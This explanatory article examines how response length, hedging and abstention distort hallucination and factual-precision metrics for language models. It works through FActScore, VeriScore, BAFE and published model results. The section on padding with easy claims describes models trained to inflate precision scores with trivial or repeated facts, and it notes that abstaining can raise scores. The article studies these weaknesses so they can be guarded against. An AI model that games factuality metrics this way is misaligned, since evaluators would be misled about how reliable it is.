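# How response length and hedging distort hallucination and truthfulness scores for language models

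## What hallucination scores count

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not they have the facts right. A hallucination usually means a plausible statement that is false or that nothing reliable supports. Developers publish hallucination rates alongside new models, and academic groups build tests to compare models on them. These rates are meant to measure how readily a model states falsehoods, but they also depend on how long the answers are, how many qualifications they contain, and how often the model declines to answer. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get very different scores.

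### Competing definitions

Researchers do not fully agree on what a hallucination is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "plausible falsehoods". To illustrate this, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also mentions a common alternative definition, which is any output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt.

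The two definitions mostly cover the same statements, but they differ in some cases. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), argues for the grounding definition and gives examples from the Olympics. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks late in 2024 where the latest Summer Games were held. The model answers "Tokyo". This is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. Now suppose the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true of the real Games, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

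Other papers count both kinds of failure as hallucination. *HAD* (2025) defines hallucination as credible-looking output that is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided, and divides it into 11 categories. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality from faithfulness, and within factuality it separates contradiction of known facts from fabrication. These choices affect scores because, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, the definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

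For studying length and hedging, it is enough to define a hallucination broadly, as a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. The definition includes unsupported statements because support is what graders, the people or language models that mark the answers, can check. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a widely used method for scoring long answers, checks whether a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia, supports each statement. A true statement that Wikipedia omits can therefore count against the model.

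### Claims and responses

A claim is one checkable factual statement taken from a response. Min and colleagues call it an atomic fact. "Marie Curie was a physicist from Warsaw who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three of them: her profession, her city and her prizes. There is a good reason to go below the level of the sentence. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues, the average sentence held 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. How a grader splits a response into claims is a subject of its own, but once the list exists the first score is a simple fraction:

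factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the response

The per-claim error rate is one minus factual precision. Min and colleagues average precision over responses and give every claim the same weight, so a birth date that is off by a day lowers a model's score as much as an invented criminal conviction.

The per-response error rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. Kalai and colleagues treat open-ended writing this way in their theory, counting a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error. They concede that it would be natural to consider degrees of error, since a biography with one false claim scores the same as one that is wrong throughout.

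A short formula connects the two rates. If a response makes *n* claims, each with probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent of each other, then all *n* claims are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a response with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error. That chance rises to 64% with twenty claims and 92% with fifty, even though the individual claims are just as accurate. The expected number of errors also grows, because it equals the number of claims times the error rate per claim.

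Independence is only an approximation. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies and checked whether one unsupported claim made the next more likely. They found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and no significant correlation between claims further apart. This supports treating claims within a response as roughly independent, at least for that model and task, but it does not account for differences between responses. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. When error rates vary this way, putting an average *p* into the formula overestimates the per-response error rate. If half of all prompts carry no risk of error and the other half carry 10% per claim, the average is 5%, but with twenty claims the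 per-response error rate is 44% instead of 64%.

Published figures for deployed models show that the two rates can change by different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to the larger number of claims per response, which is plausible. If the 23% describes a fall in claim errors, then by the formula, about a quarter more claims per response would cancel nearly all of the gain.

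Sometimes the two rates rank models differently. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 generation of models, the older model o3 has a slightly lower error rate per claim than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of its responses contain at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). It also made more correct claims per response, 7.7 against 6.8. These differences are small and could be noise, but they are in the direction the formula predicts for a model that writes more. When the number of claims hardly changes, the two rates move together. In the same chart, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI presents as o3's successor, made 7.2 correct claims per response, while its error rates fell to 4.5% per claim and 4.8% per response.

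That chart counts only major errors, and it shows them in about one in five GPT-4o responses. GPT-4o's figures imply nearly eight claims per response, and with 12.9% of claims wrong, the formula would put an error in roughly two responses out of three. Most of the difference probably comes from leaving out minor errors, and some of it from errors that cluster in difficult conversations. A per-response rate thus depends on how serious an error must be to count.

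OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) bases its "response-level hallucination rate" on whether the model makes any error, and also reports whether the model repeats the specific error a user had flagged. Neither is a per-claim rate. The response-level rate can fall because the model's claims are more accurate or because it makes fewer of them, and readers can't tell which without a count of claims.

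### Answers that make no claim

A hedge is wording that lowers the commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". A grader still has to decide whether "probably 1867" is wrong if the year was 1868. Hedging overlaps with vagueness. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date, and count leaving out details among the ways a model can signal uncertainty.

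A model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know the answer, and refuses when it declines on grounds of policy or safety, whether or not it knows. Researchers often confuse the two terms. For example, the "false refusal rate" that Bang and colleagues report is the share of answerable questions on which a model says it does not know, so it measures abstention. Their highest rate was for the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which abstained on 83% of short factual questions. It would be a serious mistake to attribute that result to over-cautious safety training.

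Coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts to answer. It determines the denominator when an error rate is calculated over attempted questions only. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper of the same name, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it made nearly three times as many errors over all questions. Among attempted questions only, the error rates are 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a much narrower gap.

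Long answers raise the same problem. Min and colleagues compute precision only over the prompts a model answers. ChatGPT declined to write about 14% of the requested biographies and scored 58.3% on the rest, while the older InstructGPT declined almost none and scored 42.5%. If each missing biography had counted as zero, the scores would have been 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would have shrunk by about half. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by abstaining too often or by writing fewer facts. Scoring rules differ in how much credit they give for abstaining.

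### Twenty facts

A hypothetical example shows how much length alone can change these scores. A model can make twenty claims about a subject. Ten are reliable, and the model gets each of these right 95% of the time. It gets each of the other ten right 60% of the time. It makes five of the reliable claims when asked for a brief answer and all twenty claims when asked for a full one. The table below adds two variations that help explain the result.

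| Answer | Factual precision | Expected errors | Expected correct facts | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: five reliable facts | 95% | 0.25 | 4.75 | about 23% |
| Long: all twenty facts | 77.5% | 4.5 | 15.5 | over 99% |
| Variation: all ten reliable facts | 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 | about 40% |
| Variation: five facts picked at random | 77.5% | about 1.1 | about 3.9 | about 73% |

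Because the twenty facts have different error rates, the chance of at least one error in the long answer is 1 − 0.95^10 × 0.60^10, or 99.6%. The model and its knowledge are the same in every row. The short answer looks excellent on precision, while the long one looks mediocre. The long answer is also almost certain to fail on the per-response error rate, but it scores more than three times as high as the short one on the number of correct facts.

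### Length as a confound, and as a cause

A confound is a feature of the output that changes the score without changing the quality being tested. Length is a familiar confound in other evaluations. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two responses. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Length usually hurts a model's hallucination score, however, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

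Correcting for length is enough only if length affects the score through arithmetic alone. That is the case in the table when the answer grows from five reliable facts to ten: precision stays at 95%, and the chance of at least one error rises from 23% to 40% purely because there are more claims. When the answer grows from ten facts to twenty, the added claims are less accurate, and the reader sees false statements that would not exist if nobody had asked for more text. The table is an invented example, but Zhao and colleagues found a similar decline in GPT-4o's biographies. Precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as they raised the requested length from 100 words to 500, which they attribute mainly to the model running out of its more reliable knowledge.

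The answer in the row with five random facts is as short as the first one, but its precision is no better than that of the full twenty, so brevity alone did not improve precision. The first answer scored well because the model led with the facts it was most likely to get right. Distinguishing those facts from less reliable ones is a real ability, and a crude correction for length could remove its effect on the score along with the arithmetic effect of length.

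Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a variable on the path between the model and its score. Length comes from the model itself, or from the model together with the request, and whether to remove its effect depends on what one wants to find out. By contrast, if one developer had tested its model on easier questions than another, everyone would want to remove the effect of that difference.

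A test of a model's knowledge should remove the effect of response length. The cleanest method is to ask about all twenty facts, one at a time. The model would then get about 15.5 right, regardless of how it writes open-ended answers. But a measure of the model's default behavior should not be adjusted for length, because the adjusted score describes answers of a length that users never receive.

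The most direct measure of harm to a reader is the number and seriousness of the false claims they receive. In the example, the long answer's per-claim error rate is 4.5 times that of the short one (22.5% against 5%), but its expected number of errors is 18 times as high. Even this count can understate the harm from the short answer, because a reader who needs the other fifteen facts may ask the same model for them, in which case many of the errors are only postponed.

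## How a response becomes a per-claim score

To calculate a per-claim error rate, the grader splits a response into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops any that can't be checked, looks for evidence, judges each remaining claim against it, and averages the results. Language models now do most of this work because people are slow and expensive. Min and colleagues spent about $4 on each biography they had checked by hand. The common methods differ at almost every step, and some of the differences change how length affects the score.

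### From FActScore to BAFE

FActScore splits a response into sentences and asks a language model to break each sentence into separate facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television shows, including ASAP. It became eight facts: that she had appeared in various shows, that she had appeared in each of the three, that each of the three is a television show, and what the acronym ASAP stands for. Wikipedia supported four of these. It did not support her appearances in the two shows other than ASAP, and the fact-checkers marked the statements that those two are television shows as irrelevant.

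FActScore counts irrelevant facts in its denominator, so this sentence scores 4 out of 8, or 50%. Without them, it would score 67%. A reader who only wanted to know which shows she had appeared in would find one correct answer out of three. Counting irrelevant facts can also affect the scores of whole systems. PerplexityAI, an assistant with a search engine, often copied off-topic search results into its biographies. Leaving out irrelevant facts would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%, but ChatGPT's only from 58.3% to about 65%.

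The automated version of FActScore retrieves passages from the subject's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether each fact is true. Min and colleagues report that it comes within two percentage points of the human score, but this depends on choosing the right variant for each system. The variant that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Its ChatGPT score was close because its mistakes happened to cancel out, and it was worse at finding individual unsupported facts than a variant that overestimated ChatGPT's score by 6.8 points.

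FActScore has two other weaknesses. It judges claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without identifying the film, and it relies on a single Wikipedia page. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps FActScore's splitting prompt but rewrites each claim to be self-contained, checks whether it is relevant, and then searches Google up to five times per claim.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticize SAFE for extracting everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and for a relevance check that discards some good claims. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with names during extraction. VeriScore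 then uses each claim itself as a Google query and judges the claim against up to ten results.

Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and asked annotators to choose the list with the least unverifiable content. Still, VeriScore's extractor seems to distinguish factual text from other text, since it found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and only 0.03 in short stories.

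Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most of the claims it counts against a model are ones that the search results neither supported nor contradicted.

BAFE, which Zhao and colleagues built for their study of response length, first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained and runs one Google search. It counts the claim as an error only if both checks fail. Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies to validate the method. They agreed with each other fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their majority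 vote served as the correct answer.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's figure is low partly because the annotators could use the whole web and FActScore could not. BAFE's figure is the best of the three, but its verdict still differs from the human majority's on about one claim in nine. GPT-4o's per-claim error rate in the length study was between 5.5% and 9.5%, so BAFE's mistakes may be as common as the errors it counts. The overall rate can still be right if the mistakes cancel out, as they did for FActScore, but you can't tell from an agreement figure whether they do.

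The choice of evidence can matter more than anything else in the pipeline. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) used VeriScore's extraction method on biographies of 183 people from the FActScore dataset. None of their six models had precision above 14.1%, whereas GPT-4o stayed above 90% on the same task under BAFE. Much of the gap probably comes from counting a claim as supported only if a limited set of retrieved documents backs it. Most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. They tested smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

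### How finely to split

The number of claims in a response depends on who or what splits it. When Min and colleagues gave human experts the facts that InstructGPT had extracted, the experts split 18% of them further and merged 34%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several automatic methods to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The average number of extracted claims that were faithful to the text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography, depending on the method, and the FActScore also changed with the method.

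In one of their examples, the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" contains two truths and two falsehoods. It scores 50% if it is split into four claims. If it is split into "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", it scores zero, because each claim contains an error. Finer splitting therefore gives partial credit to sentences that mix true and false statements.

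The effect of granularity can disappear in an average. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The biographies averaged 54.0% with FActScore's own splitter and 53.9% with the finest splitter from Wanner and colleagues' study. SAFE, which uses FActScore's splitting prompt but takes its evidence from Google and processes the claims further, gave 61.7%. In this test, at least, granularity mattered much less than the other steps.

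Judges can also wrongly accept coarse claims. A compound claim should fail if any part of it is false, but *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a judge can accept a three-part claim because strong evidence for two parts outweighs a contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same tendency to accept multi-part statements on partial evidence in its error analysis. Splitting a response too little can therefore make its score too high, even though strict judging would make it too low by failing whole claims for one false part.

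Splitting a response too finely also misses errors in how its claims are connected. If a response says that A happened because of B, both A and B may be true even though B didn't cause A. This problem is common in medicine, where a test result may mean nothing without its reference range. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) grouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 "snippets", which keep a finding together with its interpretation or a diagnosis together with its reasons. Checking snippets detected false statements at least as well as checking atomic claims, and the gains were concentrated in answers long enough to fragment.

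The grouping also changes how much one error affects the score. The answers averaged about 21 atomic claims or 9 snippets, so one false unit gives an error rate of about 5% with claims and 11% with snippets. Iqbal and colleagues keep an isolated false claim separate from its true neighbors because it could otherwise be missed in a mostly correct group.

How a method splits claims matters, as well as how finely it splits them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compared a fixed template, which breaks every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, with a flexible method, which splits each claim into as many facts as it contains. For short claims, the template produced fragments too vague to check, while the flexible method did not.

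Extractors also differ in which sentences they extract claims from. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of sentences. Of the sentences where they found none, the extractor DnD drew at least one claim from about 97%, while Claimify, the paper's own method, did so for about 12%. If a model surrounds its facts with introductions, advice and encouragement, the choice of extractor determines how much of that text counts toward the denominator.

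### Padding with easy claims

Adding claims that are almost certainly true raises precision without removing any errors. If *s* of a response's *n* claims are supported and the model adds *t* trivial true ones, precision rises from *s*/*n* to (*s* + *t*)/(*n* + *t*). A response with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 50%. Adding ten statements like "Biden is a human" raises the score to 67%, but the ten unsupported claims remain.

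Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Mistral-7B to fill biographies with either obvious facts or repetitions. FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0% with obvious facts and to 78.0% with repetitions. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with little factual knowledge, reached 82.2% by stating obvious facts. In another experiment, they made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

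The proposed remedy, CORE, filters the list of claims before any are checked. One model estimates how likely each claim is given only generic statements such as "this person exists", and less predictable claims get more weight. If a second model finds that one claim implies another, CORE keeps at most one of the two. CORE then selects the compatible set of claims with the greatest total weight, while limiting how many may misstate the original text. With the filter, the ordinary Mistral biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's obvious biographies fell to 0.7%.

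CORE's reliability depends on the models that make these judgments, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every trick. It also lowers scores for honest text. When they combined it with SAFE, the score for ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without CORE are not comparable. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) takes another approach to the problem and proposes metrics that are more sensitive to errors in important claims.

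These experiments used models trained to pad, so they don't show that ordinary assistants do it. But repetition can raise a score even when that isn't its purpose. A long answer that ends with a summary makes its main points twice, and if those points are more reliable than the details, the summary raises the answer's precision.

### Pooling claims or averaging responses

Suppose a model gives a short response with 5 claims, all supported, and a long one with 45 claims, 36 of them supported.

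| | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short response | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Long response | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Average of the two responses | | | 90% |
| All claims pooled | 50 | 41 | 82% |

The pooled figure is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote is supported. The long response supplies 90% of the claims, so it largely determines the result. The per-response average gives both responses the same weight, so each claim in the short response counts for more. One more error would lower the short response's precision by 20 points, compared with about 2 points for the long response.

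With *n* for the number of claims in a response and *p* for its precision, the gap between the two figures is

pooled precision − average precision = Cov(*n*, *p*) ÷ mean of *n*

The covariance, Cov(*n*, *p*), is negative when longer responses are less precise, and pooling then gives the model a lower score. Here the covariance is −2 and the mean number of claims is 25, so the gap is −2/25, or −8 points. If length and precision were uncorrelated, the two methods would give the same score.

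FActScore's original definition averages over responses, and Jafari and colleagues do the same. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes the score as supported facts divided by all generated facts. Read literally, that is the pooled figure. Two papers can therefore report a "FActScore" calculated in different ways.

### Responses with no claims

A response that makes no claims has a precision of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The grader can drop it, score it 1 because it contains nothing false, or score it 0 because it contains nothing useful. If the model in the example gave a third response that made no claims, its average precision would be 90%, 93% or 60%, respectively. Pooled precision would stay at 82%, since the third response adds nothing to either total.

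FActScore drops such responses, using rules that Min and colleagues wrote to detect abstentions. The table below adds PerplexityAI, and the option of scoring abstentions 1, to the earlier comparison of ChatGPT and InstructGPT:

| System | Abstained | Dropped (FActScore) | Scored 0 | Scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 42.8% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
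| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 74.2% |

The order of the three systems never changes, but ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT ranges from about 8 to 21 points. Two systems with closer scores could easily swap ranks.

Rules for detecting abstention work best when a model declines outright. One PerplexityAI response about Zamfir Arbore included a comment that his life was not well documented and that little information was available. The comment was counted as a fact, and the annotators labeled it unsupported. A statement of ignorance in the middle of an answer can therefore lower a model's score, while declining to answer at all would not.

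VeriScore's final score combines precision with a measure of how many facts a response supplies, and it is zero for any response without a supported claim. An abstention therefore scores the same as an answer in which every claim is wrong. The rule also makes little sense for fiction. The average story in Song and colleagues' test had 34 sentences but only about one verifiable claim, so a story's score could depend on a single incidental fact. They reported the fiction results separately because the task doesn't ask for facts.

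Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. In their results, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models from 2023, both had a precision of around 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Despite the similar precision, a biography from Alpaca therefore contained roughly 10 unsupported claims and one from Vicuna roughly 27.

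## Why longer answers contain more errors

Longer answers contain more errors partly because they make more claims. At a given error rate, any writer who makes more claims will make more errors on average. A model's claims may also become less reliable as it writes more, which researchers can test by comparing the error rate of its claims in answers of different lengths.

### More claims, more chances to be wrong

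GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 23% when measured by claim, but by only 3% when measured by response. Extra claims per response could account for this gap, but how many it would take depends on what OpenAI means by "23% more likely to be factually correct", which is ambiguous.

The likelier meaning is that the per-claim error rate fell by 23%. Suppose that half of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error and that errors are independent. When the error rate *p* is small, the chance that a response with *n* claims has no errors is close to e^(−*np*), where *np* is the expected number of false claims. A 3% reduction would leave 48.5% of GPT-5.5's responses with an error and 51.5% without one, so

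GPT-5.4: *np* = −ln(0.500) = 0.693

GPT-5.5: *np* = −ln(0.515) = 0.664

The expected number of false claims per response fell by only about 4%. Since each claim was 23% less likely to be false, the number of claims per response must have risen by about 24% (0.957 ÷ 0.77 = 1.24). This estimate changes little with the assumption about GPT-5.4. The increase would be 26% if 20% of its responses had contained an error, and 21% if 80% had.

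Taken literally, though, "23% more likely to be correct" means that precision itself rose by 23%, for example from 70% to 86%. In that example, the per-claim error rate would fall by more than half, and GPT-5.5 would need to make at least twice as many claims to leave the per-response error rate almost unchanged. This reading is impossible if GPT-5.4's precision was above 81%, because GPT-5.5's would then exceed 100%.

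Extra claims may not be the whole explanation. If GPT-5.5 mostly reduced errors in responses that had several, for instance from four to two, the per-claim error rate would fall but those responses would still count as wrong. The increase of a quarter therefore holds only if length explains the entire gap.

OpenAI's earlier figures for the GPT-5 generation are easier to interpret because they include the number of correct claims per response. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's chart. The last two are calculated from them, assuming the per-claim error rate was computed over all of a model's claims pooled together.

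| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | All claims per response | False claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 |

OpenAI presents gpt-5-main, the faster of the two GPT-5 models, as GPT-4o's successor. Its per-claim error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and 44% fewer of its responses contained a major error. It also made about a sixth fewer claims per response, which reduced the chance that a response contained a major error. If major errors are independent, GPT-4o made about 3.0 of them per hundred claims and gpt-5-main about 1.9. At that rate, about 13.7% of gpt-5-main's responses would have contained a major error if it had made as many claims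 as GPT-4o, a reduction of about 33% instead of 44%. Roughly a quarter of the improvement therefore came from making fewer claims. gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims, 5.9 per response instead of 6.8.

These calculations depend on the accuracy of the grader, a language model with web access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people who independently checked the grader's claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, the 25% disagreement rate is higher than any per-claim error rate in the table, so the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, but only if the grader judges every model the same way.

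For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses that six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, wrote from supplied documents. People marked every passage that the source material contradicted or did not support. Niu and colleagues then sorted the responses for each task into three groups by length and found that the average number of marked passages generally rose with length. That would happen even if the models made errors at a constant rate per word, so the rising count does not show that longer responses have a higher error rate.

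In their totals for news summaries, the longer summaries contained more errors each but slightly fewer per hundred words. Summaries of older CNN and Daily Mail articles averaged 124 words and 0.39 marked passages, or about 0.32 per hundred words. Summaries of more recent news averaged 89 words and 0.32 marked passages, or about 0.36 per hundred words. The source articles also differed, so this isn't a clean test of length, but it does show that a rising count is a poor measure of how reliable individual claims are.

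### The error rate of each claim

Zhao and colleagues tested whether claims become less reliable in longer answers by varying only the length they requested from GPT-4o, in steps of 100 words. They asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The other subjects came from LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed answers. They graded the claims with BAFE.

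Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% to 90.5% overall, and had already dropped to 92.2% at 200 words. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. In relative terms, the per-claim error rate rose by about 70% for biographies (from 5.5% to 9.5%) and about 60% for the other subjects (from 1.9% to 3.1%).

Even so, the number of claims matters more than their rising error rate. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one. The extra claims account for a factor of five, and the higher error rate for a factor of 1.7.

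The average for a whole response also doesn't show where accuracy declines. If the first hundred words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, the figures imply a per-claim error rate of about 10.1% in the second hundred words and 10.6% in the next three hundred. So most of the increase comes early, and the rate barely changes afterwards. This calculation is rough, because a long biography isn't just a short one with text added at the end. But Zhao and colleagues' figures for individual sentences show a similar pattern. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence of a biography, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

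The opening sentence of a biography usually gives a person's profession and date of birth, which are among the most widely published facts about them. The error rate seems to jump once the model moves past these basics and then level off, at least up to 500 words. These results give no evidence that it keeps rising at the same pace in much longer answers.

### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. Early errors might lead to later ones, longer preceding text might make accurate writing harder, or the model might run out of facts it can state reliably.

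Their first test of whether errors spread found only a weak correlation between neighboring claims. Even that may not show one error causing another, because neighboring claims often come from the same sentence, and a single mistake can produce two false claims when the grader splits that sentence. The test would also miss an early error that made everything after it less reliable, because it compares each claim with the average for its own response.

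Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones by changing some facts in the first sentence of a biography and having GPT-4o continue from there. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The planted errors did not spread. They lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the second sentence lost only half a point, and precision across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

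However, a wrong date of birth is a fairly weak test because little else in a biography depends on it. If the opening had called Ford a surgeon, GPT-4o would have had to either contradict itself or invent a medical career. The result shows that errors in isolated details don't spread, but errors that the rest of the answer builds on could.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports evidence that errors do carry over. It compares asking for facts one at a time with asking for the same facts together in a longer query. Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions. In the longer answers, accuracy fell steadily from the first fact requested to the last, and both errors and correct answers tended to come in runs. A shortage of well-known facts can't explain this drop, because the facts were the same in both conditions.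 The models answered only about 30% to 50% of these questions correctly, whereas GPT-4o's precision in the biographies was above 90%, so errors may spread more when the model knows less about the subject. The prompts also asked for specific facts, whereas a model writing a biography chooses which facts to include.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of preceding text by asking for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied in length. Only the second, which was always 200 words about their career, was scored. When the early-life section grew from 100 words to about 400, precision in the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the personal-life section grew from about 150 words to 450, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. A few hundred extra words of earlier text therefore made no noticeable difference. The experiment did not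 test the thousands of words that can build up in a long conversation.

One experiment tested whether GPT-4o was running out of reliable facts by changing how much it wrote about each topic while keeping the total length the same. In one condition, the model wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate response, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two responses, each with 200 words on both topics, so it could stop sooner on each topic within a response. Precision was 86.02% in the single-topic responses and 88.27% in the two-topic ones. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.49% and 85.35%. Across all the topic pairs tested, the two-topic advantage ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 points.

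Of the three explanations, the model running out of reliable facts fits these results best, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is the main cause. But part of the measured decline could come from true claims that BAFE couldn't confirm, because it counts any unconfirmed claim as an error. The last hundred words about someone's childhood are likely to contain obscure details, which are harder to confirm even when they are true. Human checks of early and late claims, reported separately, would show how much of the decline comes from this.

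In one example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it dated the appointment to 2009, which they mark as false. The error was in a fact that both versions included, rather than in an obscure detail added to the longer one.

The study's main limitation is that it tested only one model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, chosen partly because it follows length instructions well. Earlier research had been inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues note that Min and colleagues found more errors in later parts of a response, while Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. Many current assistants can search the web while they write. If accuracy falls in longer answers mainly because the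 model runs out of facts, it should fall less for these assistants. Zhao and colleagues suggest retrieval as a remedy but did not test it.

### Answers based on supplied documents

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model used supplied text to answer 50 questions from three reading and question-answering benchmarks. The prompts asked for one short sentence, an answer based on the context, or a detailed answer with supporting facts, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the answers were faithful to the source. Longer answers scored lower. The correlation between length and score was −0.56 on SQuAD v2, whose questions usually have answers of a few words. It was only about −0.25 on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and neither of these weaker correlations was statistically significant.

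This pattern may occur because models make errors when an answer is longer than their source material can support. If the answer to a question is a single name, the model has to add other material to give a detailed response. The samples are too small to establish this, with only 10 to 22 questions per benchmark, but a study of medical messages also suggests it.

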